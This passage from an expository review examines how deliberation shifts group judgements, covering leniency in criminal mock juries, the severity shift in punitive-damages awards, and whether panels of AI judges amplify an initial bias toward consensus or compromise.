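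The 1984 and 1988 results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Tied groups leaned toward acquittal in both experiments, but only the later one tested conditions under which the theory makes a clear prediction, so its result deserves more weight. Tied groups of four are a special case, however. They show that acquittal has an advantage when numbers are equal, but not how large a majority for conviction must be before that advantage stops mattering.

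The effect of the legal instruction also depends on the defendant. MacCoun's thesis also varied the defendant's photograph. The students' private first verdicts did not depend on whether the defendant was attractive, but the groups' verdicts did. After deliberation, the average guilt rating fell from 12.19 to 9.47 for attractive defendants, but only from 12.28 to 11.82 for unattractive ones. Among the four-person groups that began evenly split, all four with an attractive defendant acquitted, while the ten with an unattractive defendant produced three convictions, three acquittals and four hung juries.

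*Emergence of Extralegal Bias During Jury Deliberation* (MacCoun, 1990) describes the same pattern. Juries normally shift toward acquittal in close cases, so MacCoun interpreted this to mean that unattractive defendants did not receive the usual benefit of the doubt. An earlier experiment by Valerie Hans and Anthony Doob fits this reading. They gave mock jurors a burglary case and told half of them that the defendant had a previous conviction for burglary. Individually, 45% of the jurors who knew about the conviction voted to convict, compared with 40% of the others. After deliberation, 40% of the juries that knew about it found the defendant guilty, and none of the other juries did.

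Two panels with nearly the same first votes and the same standard of proof can shift by very different amounts. Reasonable doubt allows jurors to acquit, but whether they do seems to depend partly on how they feel about the defendant.

### The dispute over real juries

Devine, Olafson and colleagues (2004), in *Explaining Jury Verdicts*, looked for the same pattern in 79 criminal trials in Indiana. Laboratory research with mock juries had suggested that juries without at least two thirds of their members on one side would mostly acquit or hang. In Indiana, 75% of these juries convicted, which was, if anything, a bias toward severity. That percentage rests on a small number of cases, because it covers only the more evenly divided juries among the 79.

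Waters and Hans, in *A Jury of One*, used a larger sample, 367 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. After the trials, 92% of jurors answered questionnaires. Juries convicted 89% of the time when a substantial majority favoured conviction on the first vote, and acquitted 87% of the time when a substantial majority favoured acquittal. Waters and Hans saw no sign of an asymmetry between the two kinds of majority.

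This is good evidence against a large asymmetry among juries that start with a strong majority. It is less informative about close cases, where the mock-jury experiments found the effect. Of the juries that were closely split on the first vote, 80% reached a verdict, but that figure combines convictions and acquittals. Jurors also gave their reports from memory, and those from the same trial sometimes disagreed about how the vote had gone.

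In the questionnaires, Waters and Hans also asked jurors what they would have decided as a "one-person jury". In 38% of the juries, at least one juror's answer contradicted the jury's overall verdict, so jurors who vote with the majority have not necessarily changed their minds. But nearly a quarter of jurors reported changing their minds during deliberation, so Kalven and Zeisel's comparison with developing a photograph understates the effect of deliberation.

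Kerr and MacCoun, proponents of the asymmetry, replied in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?* (2012) that the way researchers had coded the data from real juries tended to hide any leniency. When they corrected for this in three of the field studies, the asymmetry appeared, though it was weaker than in mock juries.

They attribute the difference in size to the evidence. Experimenters usually design mock trials to be close, as MacCoun did with the car theft, while the evidence in a typical real trial is more one-sided. This could weaken the asymmetry in two ways. First, even splits are rarer when the evidence is strong. If half of all jurors would convict, a jury of twelve starts at six-six about 23% of the time, but if 80% would convict, less than 2% of the time. Second, when a jury does start at six-six despite strong evidence, the jurors for acquittal are defending a weaker case. The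 prosecution's arguments may then persuade some of them to convict, and outweigh the advantage that reasonable doubt gives the side for acquittal.

This would help explain the convictions in Indiana without abandoning the theory, and it fits persuasive-arguments theory's claims about the content of discussion. It also makes the asymmetry hard to test in real juries, because researchers can't vary the split while holding the evidence constant, as they can with mock juries. Kerr and MacCoun add that if real juries showed no asymmetry at all, we should wonder whether jurors were applying the reasonable-doubt standard.

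That last point is a reason to want the asymmetry to exist, but it isn't evidence for it. The reanalysis was also done by the two researchers with the most invested in the idea, but they used data that others had collected and reported a modest result. Given the experiments, a weak asymmetry in real juries is more plausible than none, and much more plausible than one as strong as the experiments found.

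### How large a majority outweighs the asymmetry

Edwards's model of deliberation gives a rough estimate of where leniency turns into harshness. It describes deliberation as a series of rounds. In each round, one wavering juror from each faction decides which side to join. If k of the n jurors currently favour guilt, each waverer chooses guilt with probability

p_k = (k − 1) / 2n + 1/4

This formula gives half its weight to the juror's own ambivalence, which is evenly balanced, and half to the relative size of the guilty faction after subtracting one member. Edwards justifies the subtraction by the burden of proof and by MacCoun and Kerr's findings. The guilty faction gains a member if both waverers choose guilt, loses one if both choose acquittal, and otherwise stays the same size. The rounds continue until everyone agrees, so the model has no hung juries.

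For a jury of twelve tied six-six, p_k is 11/24, or about 0.46. The guilty faction therefore gains a member with probability 0.21 and loses one with probability 0.29. Each loss makes the next one more likely, so a small disadvantage grows. Over the full deliberation, a tied jury convicts 28% of the time, and a jury that starts seven to five for guilt is equally likely to convict or acquit. A majority of eight gets its verdict 72% of the time if it favours conviction and 96% of the time if it favours acquittal.

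Combining these figures with the formula for first votes gives a model of jury verdicts. Edwards takes several estimates of p from Rita Simon's experiments, in which people on jury duty judged re-enacted trials where the defendant pleaded insanity. In one trial, 41% of them would have convicted, and Edwards puts the probability of a guilty verdict at 19%. In another, 64% would have convicted under one legal definition of insanity and 76% under a different one. If we ignore the lawyers' right to remove jurors, the model gives conviction rates of about 62% and 83%, so changing the definition would shift jury verdicts by 21 points, compared with 12 points for individual jurors.

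In the model, juries of twelve shift from leniency to harshness when about two thirds of jurors favour conviction. The result differs for smaller juries because subtracting one member matters more in a small group. A tied jury of six convicts 21% of the time, close to the 20% in the earlier example, but a jury of six with four members for guilt convicts only 52% of the time. At p = 0.7, juries of six would convict 58% of defendants, compared with 78% under the simple majority scheme.

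Edwards reports that the model agrees with verdicts from five decades of jury research. But the model isn't independent evidence for the asymmetry, because it assumes the asymmetry. Without the subtraction, the break-even point would be exactly one half for a jury of any size. If the asymmetry in real juries is as weak as Kerr and MacCoun's reanalysis suggests, the break-even point for a real jury of twelve is probably between one half and two thirds.

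## When does deliberation make punishment harsher?

Deliberation tends to make punishment harsher when a group leans toward punishing and has to state the punishment as an amount with no upper limit, such as a sum of money. The main evidence is an experiment on punitive damages, which a civil defendant pays on top of compensation as a punishment and a warning to others. Mock juries that set an award in dollars usually went above the median of their members' first judgements, a rise called a severity shift. When juries instead rated the punishment that defendants deserved on a scale from 0 to 8, high ratings rose but low ratings fell.

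### The experiment with 509 juries

*Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) reported the experiment, in which 3,048 people eligible for jury service in Phoenix, Arizona, formed 509 mock juries of about six members each. They watched a video of an actor summarizing one of fifteen personal-injury cases and followed along with a script. In one case, a child swallowed medicine from a bottle with a supposedly childproof cap and suffered permanent damage to her respiratory system. In the summary, a jury had already ordered the manufacturer to pay $200,000 in compensation.

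About half of the participants first rated how severe the punishment should be, from 0 ("none") to 8 ("extremely severe"). The other half named an award in dollars. Each jury then had thirty minutes to agree unanimously on an answer to the same question. Everyone then repeated both steps on the other scale. 91% of juries agreed on a rating and 82% agreed on an award.

Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, reviews the results for dollar awards. Of the juries that awarded anything, 83% awarded more than the median of their members' first judgements, and 27% awarded at least as much as the highest.

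Sunstein and colleagues measured the shift by rank, so that one enormous award could not dominate the results. They put the six first judgements in order and inserted the jury's verdict, making seven amounts. A verdict at the median ranks fourth, so the shift as a share of the largest possible rise is

shift = (rank of verdict − 4) / 3

A jury that goes above all its members ranks seventh and scores 100%. A jury that goes above all but one scores 67%.

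### Juries whose median was zero

The median of six jurors' preferred awards is zero only if at least four of them would award nothing. According to Feigenson, almost all the juries that made an award had a majority in favour of one beforehand, so hardly any awards came from juries whose median was zero. This suggests that juries decide in two steps. The majority first settles whether to punish, much as the first-ballot majority usually settles a criminal verdict. If the jury punishes, discussion then tends to raise the amount.

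These juries may explain why the researchers described the same data in two ways. *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, an earlier working paper by Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, reported that deliberation made large awards larger and small awards smaller. Juries were harsher than individual jurors when the misconduct was moderate or serious, but more lenient when it was minor. That sounds like ordinary group polarization, whereas the published article describes a general rise above the median. The working paper also reported that 21% of juries, not 27%, matched or exceeded their highest member.

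Both descriptions can be true if they use different baselines. Suppose that before deliberating, four jurors would award nothing and two would award $60,000 each, and the jury then awards nothing. The jury hasn't shifted from its median, but it has become more lenient relative to its mean, which was $20,000. If many juries in cases of minor misconduct were like this, the average award in those cases would fall, even if most of the juries that awarded something went above their medians.

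### Rhetorical asymmetry

Sunstein and colleagues attribute the severity shift to what they call a rhetorical asymmetry, meaning that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. A juror who wants to raise an award against a corporation can say that a company of its size would barely notice the current figure, while a juror who wants to lower it has to explain why a company that injured a child should pay less. In criminal juries, a similar asymmetry favors leniency.

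Low ratings fell after deliberation, so arguments for severity can't always be more persuasive. Any advantage they have must be specific to money, or at least to amounts without an upper limit. We still can't tell whether awards rose because of the arguments or because of the way jurors combined their numbers.

Feigenson finds it plausible that jurors who argue for higher awards have a rhetorical advantage, but says the idea is hard to develop much further without analysing what jurors said. Researchers would need to know whether jurors offered more arguments for raising awards than for lowering them, and whether other jurors changed their figures in response. Feigenson also suspects that part of the apparent advantage is the statistical pull of very large awards.

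Group polarization is another possible explanation. The only obvious neutral point on a dollar scale is zero. If zero is neutral, every jury with a median above zero already leans toward harshness, so polarization predicts that its award will rise. Zero also meant no punishment on the rating scale, but juries that started with low ratings moved down, as if the neutral point were higher. Different neutral points would then explain why the two scales produced different shifts, without assuming that harsh arguments have a special advantage.

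Whichever explanation is right, the rise isn't necessarily a mistake. Feigenson points out that jurors may hear good new reasons for an award, as persuasive-arguments theory predicts, and sensibly conclude that the defendant deserves a heavier punishment than they first thought. There is no agreed correct award to check the result against.

### How much is arithmetic?

Some of the shift could occur even if nobody made a persuasive argument. Suppose six jurors would award $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $500,000 and $5 million. Their median is $250,000. If they average their figures, the verdict is $1,025,000, which is more than four times the median and higher than five of the six jurors wanted. By the rank measure, the shift is 67% of the maximum.

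The juror at $5 million causes nearly all of this. If that juror had said $600,000, the average would have been about $292,000, only slightly above the median. Dollar awards are often skewed this way because they cannot go below zero but have no upper limit. A scale from 0 to 8 limits the problem. Ratings of 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 8 are also skewed, but their mean (3.3) is less than one point above their median (2.5).

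But averaging can't explain the whole severity shift. An average is always below the highest figure unless everyone starts with the same one, yet 27% of the juries that made an award matched or exceeded their highest member's initial figure. Some of these juries may have started in agreement or adopted their harshest member's figure, but neither is averaging. Sunstein and colleagues made this argument themselves, and Feigenson accepts it.

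Jurors who would award nothing create a different problem. Suppose the first judgements are $0, $0, $100,000, $200,000, $300,000 and $400,000, with a median of $150,000. The four who favour an award persuade the other two that one is justified. Those two have no figure of their own to defend, so the jury settles on $250,000, the median of the other four figures. This is $100,000 above the original median, although discussion did not raise the typical figure among the jurors who wanted an award from the start.

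The 83% figure covers only juries that made an award. It would include this jury, but not one with the same first judgements in which the two opponents won and the verdict was zero. The figure so overstates how often deliberation raised awards across all juries, by an amount that depends on how many juries dropped to zero.

The experiment also had no re-ask control, because all the participants served on juries. Feigenson adds that the researchers reported no significance tests, although the shift looks large enough to pass one.

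### Why dollar awards vary so much

Schkade and colleagues describe their earlier experiment on how people use the two kinds of scale, in which 899 people in Austin, Texas, judged personal-injury cases without deliberating. The researchers formed "synthetic juries" by drawing twelve people's answers at random and taking the median, then checked whether one synthetic jury's answers predicted another's. According to Feigenson, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.89 for ratings of outrage and punishment, but only 0.42 for dollar awards.

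Schkade and colleagues compare setting an award to perception experiments in which people rate the loudness of sounds with numbers. People's ratings vary widely unless the experimenter supplies a reference point, called a modulus, such as a sound that counts as 10. Jurors have no modulus for money, so two jurors may agree that a company behaved outrageously, but one may consider $100,000 a severe punishment and the other $10 million.

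The dollar awards may have been less inconsistent than the difference between the correlations suggests. Feigenson notes that people have less room to disagree on a short scale, and that a correlation of 0.42 is about as strong as the one between American law students' admission test scores and first-year grades.

After deliberating, actual juries gave awards that were more spread out than averages of six individual awards drawn at random. In the five cases with the highest awards, the median award was $10 million, but a tenth of awards were $510,000 or less and another tenth were $29 million or more. A lack of reference points could explain both the spread and the upward shift, since a jury can multiply its award by ten but can't cut it below zero.

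Schkade and colleagues suggested asking juries for a rating on a bounded scale and converting it into money by some other method. That would probably reduce the variation, but it wouldn't remove the effect of discussion, because juries also became more extreme on the rating scale.

Another option is to supply reference points. *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (Vidmar, 2004) cites an experiment by Michael Saks and colleagues in which mock jurors saw both a low and a high example of a compensatory award. Their awards varied less than those of jurors who saw no examples, but were no smaller on average.

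### The dispute over the mock trials

Vidmar made the most detailed criticism of the experiment. The summary of the childproof-cap case had thirteen sentences, and only two gave the defendant's side. The other eleven included damaging facts, such as a high failure rate for the caps and an internal memo that played down the risk. Jurors who read it would mostly have arguments for punishment to share, so any polarization would make them harsher. Vidmar predicted that a balanced trial would produce no shift, or more shifts toward lower awards.

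Vidmar also objected to the thirty-minute limit and to having each person judge on both scales, because the first discussion could affect the second answer. Real jurors spend days or weeks hearing witnesses and lawyers from both sides, and a defendant's lawyer can propose a lower figure.

Some other experiments support the criticism. Martin Kaplan and Charles Miller played mock juries a recording of facts that either incriminated or exonerated a criminal defendant. Discussion moved juries toward guilt when the facts were incriminating and away from it when they were exonerating. In another experiment, Stephan Landsman, Saks and colleagues showed people a two-and-a-half-hour filmed trial in which actors presented both sides of a case about a toxic product. Saks told Vidmar that the results showed no sign that deliberation raised damages, and that when one trial covered all the issues, juries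 could be expected to award less than individual jurors who had not deliberated.

Shea Adams and Bourgeois (2006), in *Separating Compensatory and Punitive Damage Award Decisions by Trial Bifurcation*, also found that deliberation can lower dollar awards. They gave 59 mock juries a case about a defective product. Deliberation lowered compensatory awards when the injury was mild and raised them when it was severe. Compensation is meant to match a loss, which may give jurors a reference point they lack when setting a punishment. But the result rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which deliberation raises awards on any open-ended dollar scale.

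One-sided summaries probably explain some of the severity shift, but not all of the results. Vidmar counted the sentences in the summary of only one of the fifteen cases, and according to Feigenson, most participants seem to have opposed punitive damages in several of the others. A bias against defendants also doesn't explain why discussion lowered punishment ratings that were already low.

The researchers addressed criticism of this kind in their 2002 book on punitive damages, which reprinted the experiment. They admitted that a simulation could not reproduce the gravity of a real trial. But they said that most of their cases came from real ones, that they had taken the jury instructions from actual trials, and that their participants were all eligible to be jurors. They also said that they had obtained similar results in repeated experiments.

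Their replies to individual critics mostly defended other studies from the same research programme. Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Reply to Vidmar*, responded to criticism of a study that examined whether juries award punitive damages when they shouldn't. Hastie and Viscusi (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, defended an experiment on hindsight in which judges and citizens assessed a railway company's conduct without deliberating. They agreed that the lack of deliberation was a reason for caution, but argued that flaws in the materials could not explain the difference between judges and citizens, because both groups had read the same materials.

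That defence works less well for the severity shift, because the summary also supplied most of the arguments the jurors could use in discussion. A bias in it could therefore affect the size and direction of the shift as well as the starting point. The summary's brevity alone can't explain the shift, since the jurors read the same summary before both their first and final judgements.

Both sides also had a stake in the wider dispute. Exxon funded the research and cited it when appealing a punitive award of about $5 billion over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Vidmar had helped draft a brief to the US Supreme Court that disputed the programme's conclusions.

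Real punitive damages awards can be used to test this only indirectly, by comparing juries with judges, who decide alone. If discussion raises awards substantially, juries should award more than judges in similar cases. Vidmar cites a study by Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues of 1996 trials in 45 large American counties. After controlling for the type of case, they found no substantial evidence that juries awarded punitive damages more often than judges, or awarded more relative to compensation, though juries' awards varied more. This is evidence against a very large severity shift in real trials, but not against a modest one, because jurors might start with lower figures than judges and raise them in discussion.

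### Punishment and guilt

Asking a group about punishment instead of guilt doesn't by itself make the group harsher. In Myers and Kaplan's traffic cases, recommended punishments moved the same way as guilt ratings, becoming milder when the evidence was weak. The direction of the shift also depends on the scale and on what the group has to prove.

| What the group decided | Possible answers | Direction after discussion |
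|---|---|---|
| Guilt in MacCoun's close car-theft case | Guilty or not guilty | More lenient |
| How severely to punish a civil defendant | 0 to 8 | Low ratings fell, high ratings rose |
| How much to award in punitive damages | Zero dollars or more, with no maximum | Usually harsher than the median, if the jury awarded anything |
| How much compensation to award, in Shea Adams and Bourgeois | Zero dollars or more | Lower for mild injuries, higher for severe ones |

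In a criminal trial, jurors must choose between two verdicts, and reasonable doubt gives them a reason to choose the lenient one. A jury setting an award can compromise on any figure, and no similar rule favors the lower of two reasonable amounts.

The standard of proof can change within one trial. In Florida, according to Vidmar, jurors need "clear and convincing evidence" of serious misconduct before they may award punitive damages, but they settle disputed facts about the amount by a lower standard, the greater weight of the evidence. A divided jury might therefore shift toward leniency when deciding whether to punish, but if it decided to punish, it could shift toward harshness when setting the amount.

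Nobody has shown that deliberation makes the same jury both more lenient about guilt and harsher about punishment. Sunstein and colleagues varied the punishment scale but not the standard of proof, while MacCoun and Kerr varied the standard of proof but asked only about guilt. An experiment that varied both would show whether a stricter standard limits the size of a punishment or only makes juries less likely to impose one.

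## Do AI panels move further in the direction they already lean?

AI judges usually move closer together when they see one another's answers, but they don't reliably move further in the direction they already lean. When they choose between two options, a slight majority can become unanimous. If they rate on a scale instead, they can also meet in the middle, as they mostly did in an AI version of a classic experiment on human group polarization.

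### From a slight lean to a consensus

The main evidence that discussion amplifies a lean comes from *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, ICML 2026). In one experiment, six copies of the same model judged 148 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot test. GPT-3.5 had written one answer in each pair and GPT-4 the other. Each copy first chose the better answer alone. In later rounds, it saw the other copies' choices and was told to revise and improve its own based on their opinions. Okawa ran the experiment once with GPT-3.5 judges and once with GPT-4 judges, and measured how strongly they favoured answers by their own model.

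In the other experiment, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano each chose five assets to invest $10,000 in, then revised their portfolios after seeing the others'. Here, bias meant the share of the money invested in American stocks.

When the models' answers contained little randomness, a modest bias in the first round became a consensus within one or two more rounds, and the MT-Bench judges agreed less often with human raters. With more randomness, the initial bias influenced the panels less.

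The MT-Bench judges exchanged their choices but not their reasons, so persuasive-arguments theory can't explain why their bias grew. Their situation was closer to that of the students in Myers and colleagues' study who stated their positions without discussing them.

### Sampling temperature

Okawa controlled the randomness with the sampling temperature, which determines how often a model picks something other than its most likely next word. At temperature T, the software raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most likely word even more likely, and higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer to equal.

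Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of preferring the first of two answers at a temperature of 1:

| Temperature | Chance of choosing the first answer | Expected votes for it among six copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 57% | 3.4 |
| 1.0 | 60% | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 5.9 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the six copies would be almost unanimous before seeing each other's votes. A strong bias in the final round at low temperature is therefore weak evidence that discussion caused it. The growth of the bias after the first round is better evidence, but Okawa compared temperatures and rounds without a re-ask control, so some of that growth could come from asking the judges to revise their answers.

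### Okawa's equation

Okawa explains the results with an equation that physicists developed for magnets, in which each atom tends to align with its neighbours:

m(t+1) = tanh[β(J·m(t) + h)]

- m(t) is the balance of votes in round t, meaning the votes for one option minus the votes for the other, divided by the number of judges. If the options are "unsafe" and "safe", m is +1 when everyone votes "unsafe", −1 when everyone votes "safe", and 0 when the panel is evenly split.
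- J is conformity, or how strongly the other judges' votes pull on each judge.
- h is the judges' built-in bias toward one option, which acts on them whatever the others choose.
- β is the inverse of the noise. Okawa sets it to 1/T, so lowering the temperature strengthens both conformity and bias.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, turns the total pull, x = β(J·m + h), into a number between −1 and +1. Each judge votes for the positive option with probability eˣ / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ) and for the other option with the remaining probability. The difference between the two probabilities is tanh x, which is the expected balance in the next round.

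When x is small, tanh x is close to x, so if the judges have no built-in bias, each round multiplies a slight lean by about βJ. The lean shrinks until it disappears if βJ is below 1, but if βJ is above 1, it grows until most of the panel agrees and stays that way, or "locks in". Okawa therefore treats βJ = 1 as the threshold.

Now suppose the judges have a slight bias toward the positive option, with βh = 0.05:

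| βJ | First votes | After 1 round | After 2 | After 4 | After 6 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +0.20 | +0.34 | +0.50 | +0.78 | +0.86 | +0.88 |
| 1.5 | −0.20 | −0.24 | −0.31 | −0.49 | −0.69 | −0.83 |
| 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.12 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.08 | +0.09 | +0.10 |

At βJ = 1.5, both panels move further in the direction of their first votes, and one of them stays on the side opposite the judges' own bias. At βJ = 0.5, the first votes stop mattering after a few rounds, and both panels settle near +0.1, about twice the balance that the bias would produce without conformity.

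In a panel of five, a three-two split gives a balance of +0.2 and a two-three split gives −0.2, so the first two rows differ by only one judge's first vote. If that vote was nearly random, the same panel could reach opposite verdicts on the same case on different days.

Even strong conformity doesn't always move a panel further in the direction it first leaned. With βJ = 1.5 and a small positive bias of βh = 0.05, a panel ends up negative only if it starts below about −0.10, so one that starts at −0.05 ends at +0.88. At this bias, a panel can settle on the negative side only if βJ is above about 1.18. The threshold is exactly 1 only for unbiased judges.

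The panels in Okawa's experiments locked in faster than those in the table. To lock in within two rounds, a panel would need a much higher βJ. At βJ = 5, a panel that starts at +0.2 reaches +0.78 after one round and more than +0.99 after two.

### Testing the equation

The equation describes the average behaviour of a very large group. A panel of three to ten judges is more erratic because one vote can change the balance considerably. Okawa's version for small panels adds random noise, which makes the sudden change at the threshold gradual. It also adds up the influence of every peer a judge can see, so judges who see fewer peers should reach a weaker consensus, and Okawa found that they did.

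To test the equation, Okawa used choices with no right answer, such as picking one of two neutral symbols or assigning a task to either "Jane" or "John". Okawa then added a bias of known size by making the models more likely to produce a particular word. At low temperatures, even a weak added bias made panels of GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 nearly unanimous. Higher temperatures weakened the effect.

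Okawa also estimated each model's conformity from the changes between rounds. On the task with names, DeepSeek V3 conformed most, and the Llama models and a Qwen model also conformed. The GPT models had negative estimates, as if they tended to react against the majority.

The negative estimates are hard to reconcile with the explanation based on conformity. When J is negative, judges move away from the majority, so a lasting consensus has to come from their built-in bias, which low temperatures magnify even if the judges never interact. Both realistic experiments used GPT models. Perhaps these models conform more when judging answers than when assigning tasks, or perhaps the instruction to revise changed their choices. Okawa's results don't show which explanation is right.

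### Mixing different judges

According to the equation, mixing different judges makes lock-in less likely. For a mixed panel, Okawa calculates the tanh term separately for each judge and averages the results. Judges with different biases respond most sharply at different balances, so the average response is more gradual.

Suppose that βJ is 1.5 for every judge, but βh is +0.8 for half of them and −0.8 for the other half. Near an even split, each round multiplies a slight lean by

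1.5 × (1 − tanh² 0.8) = 0.84

instead of by 1.5. Leans shrink, and the panel stays divided even though each judge is as conformist as before.

Okawa tested this with panels of three at a temperature of 1.2. As the added bias varied, the final balance ranged from −0.7 to +0.5 in panels of identical models, but only from −0.5 to +0.2 in panels that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3. Okawa estimated the models' conformity and bias from the panels of identical models alone, and the equation still closely predicted the mixed panels' results, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve to known results. But some of the narrower range in mixed panels would occur without discussion, because opposite biases cancel out when votes are pooled.

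Mixing temperatures made less difference. For the MT-Bench judges, replacing a uniform temperature of 1.5 with a range from 1.3 to 1.7 lowered the measure of bias from 0.895 to 0.876, well within the margin of error. For investments, a range from 1.4 to 1.6 lowered it from 0.918 to 0.898. Both changes are in the predicted direction but too small to justify choosing a mixed panel.

### Judges who argue with a critic

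*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied bias in a different kind of debate. A judge compared two answers, a critic challenged the verdict, and the judge either revised it or kept it. This continued for three rounds, and the judge's last verdict counted. The instructions encouraged the critic to disagree.

For each of four biases, the researchers changed something that should not affect the verdict and checked how often the verdict stayed the same. They used 919 pairs of answers from two collections. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for how much this rate fell between the judge's solo verdict and the end of the first round.

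| Bias | What changed | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The order of the two answers | 7.1 to 11.7 |
| Verbosity | The length of one answer | 7.2 to 9.6 |
| Chain-of-thought | Whether the judge first reasoned through the question alone | 8.9 to 13.3 |
| Bandwagon | Whether the prompt said that most people preferred one answer | 2.9 to 6.0 |

By this measure, all four biases grew in the first round, with bandwagon bias growing the least. None grew significantly afterwards. Bandwagon bias fell by about half a percentage point in the third round, and the others stayed roughly the same.

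These figures show that debate made the judges less consistent, but not necessarily more biased, because consistency would also fall if debate only made verdicts more random. For example, DeepSeek-V3 debating a copy of itself gave the same verdict in both orders 82% of the time before the debate and about 72% after one round. If we ignore ties, randomly reversing 9% of its verdicts would produce the same drop. To tell bias from randomness, Ma and colleagues would have needed to repeat debates under the same conditions and see how often the verdicts differed.

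The choice of critic also mattered. On the MT-Bench pairs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge was consistent 77% of the time when the order of the answers changed. This fell to 75% after a round with a Llama critic and to 59% after a round with DeepSeek-V3. Ma and colleagues also modified a critic so that the order of the answers could not affect it. With this critic, GPT-4o mini's consistency on the same pairs rose from 79% alone to 83% after three rounds, so debate doesn't have to increase position bias.

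When a final judge read several other judges' verdicts without a debate, overall consistency was only 1 to 2 points lower than for a single judge, and position bias did not change significantly. The disagreement built into the debates may have caused much of the larger drop in consistency there.

### Meeting in the middle

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested group polarization more directly, using an experiment modelled on Moscovici and Zavalloni's. Four copies of a model started with assigned ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, averaging 1.5. They discussed a question until they agreed, and then each gave a new rating. If they polarized as people do, their average should have risen.

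Across 24 combinations of model and prompt wording, the average change was −0.09 (standard deviation 0.56, 95% confidence interval about −0.33 to +0.15). The French students' two attitudes became more extreme by 0.28 and 0.48 points. The AI groups might have a small tendency to polarize, but it is probably weaker than the students'.

In 21 of the 24 runs, the group's final average was between 1 and 2, which looks like a compromise around the starting average. But the results varied with the wording. One description of the participants produced an average shift of −0.44, and in twelve earlier trial runs with the same starting ratings, the groups' consensus moved 0.58 points toward neutral.

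There was also little discussion. The groups averaged 2.5 speaking turns, so in a typical run at least one of the four participants said nothing. Liu and colleagues added a sentence to each participant's description to see what would produce polarization. When participants were described as preferring to say what they really think over settling in the middle, the number of turns rose to 6.2, but there was no clear effect on the final ratings. When they were described as readier to agree with unfamiliar arguments, the average rating rose by 0.19, which could be chance. Only describing them as reluctant to hold up the group had a clear effect on the ratings, lowering the average by 0.23.

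Persuasive-arguments theory suggests one reason the groups did not polarize. The participants were copies of one model with different assigned ratings, so they may have had mostly the same arguments available. Discussion would then give them nothing new, as in the earlier example of judges who all know the same three arguments. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and groups of different models might behave differently.

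Models also converge in other experiments. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), copies of a small Llama model tended to agree by the end of a debate without being told to seek consensus, and they agreed more after seven rounds than after three. But agreement was measured by how similar the final positions were, which doesn't show whether the copies compromised or converged on an extreme.

### Why the results differ

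The answer format probably explains much of the difference. Judges who vote "safe" or "unsafe" can't agree on a verdict halfway between the two, so if a panel split three to two moves toward agreement, it has to end at or near one extreme. Judges who give ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 can agree on 1.5. The same tendency to agree would therefore look like amplification in Okawa's MT-Bench experiment and compromise in Liu and colleagues'.

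If a panel moves from four of six votes for "unsafe" to all six, its majority verdict stays the same, but the extra agreement could mislead someone who takes a unanimous vote as a sign of certainty.

Panels can still polarize on a graded scale. The investment panels moved toward a more extreme share of American stocks, which can take any value from 0% to 100%. This is only a partial exception, since each judge chose separate assets and could copy the others' picks. Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2025) report a clearer one in *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents*. They had models with assigned personalities and opinions discuss a policy on a simulated forum for five rounds, using a five-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The small and medium-sized models moved further toward the extremes than the leading commercial models did, mostly toward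 support.

Temperature could also contribute, but no experiment described here varied it while judges gave ratings on a scale. In Okawa's equation, a low temperature makes judges more likely to agree on one of two options. On a scale, a low temperature might instead make them settle on the same compromise more consistently.

The studies also differed in their instructions and starting positions. Okawa's judges had to revise their answers in light of the others' opinions, Liu and colleagues' participants had to reach agreement, and Ma and colleagues' critic had a reason to disagree. Okawa's judges chose their own first answers, so their lean reflected the model's preferences. Liu and colleagues assigned the starting ratings, which may not have matched the ones the model would have chosen, and a panel can move from its first votes toward the model's usual answer.

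### Older and newer models

The evidence for amplification comes mainly from old models. Okawa's GPT-3.5 version dates from November 2023, and the GPT-4.1 models from April 2025. Ma and colleagues used models released between July 2024 and January 2025. Liu and colleagues used newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4 26B, but none was among the strongest available. The models' age could therefore explain part of the difference between amplification and compromise.

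Lin and colleagues found large differences even among models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o moved toward the majority on 19.45% of its opportunities to change position, while o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so on only 3.13%. If reasoning generally makes models less likely to conform, panels of newer models should lock in on the majority's position less often.

More recent results don't show such a simple trend. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026), groups of ten copies of a model discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. A six-item questionnaire measured their opinions on a scale from −1 to +1. In a re-ask control, the copies answered the questionnaire just as often but without discussion. The standard deviation of opinions started at 0.47 in every group, and the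 table compares the final values.

| Model | Spread without discussion | Spread after discussion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | −0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | +0.09 |

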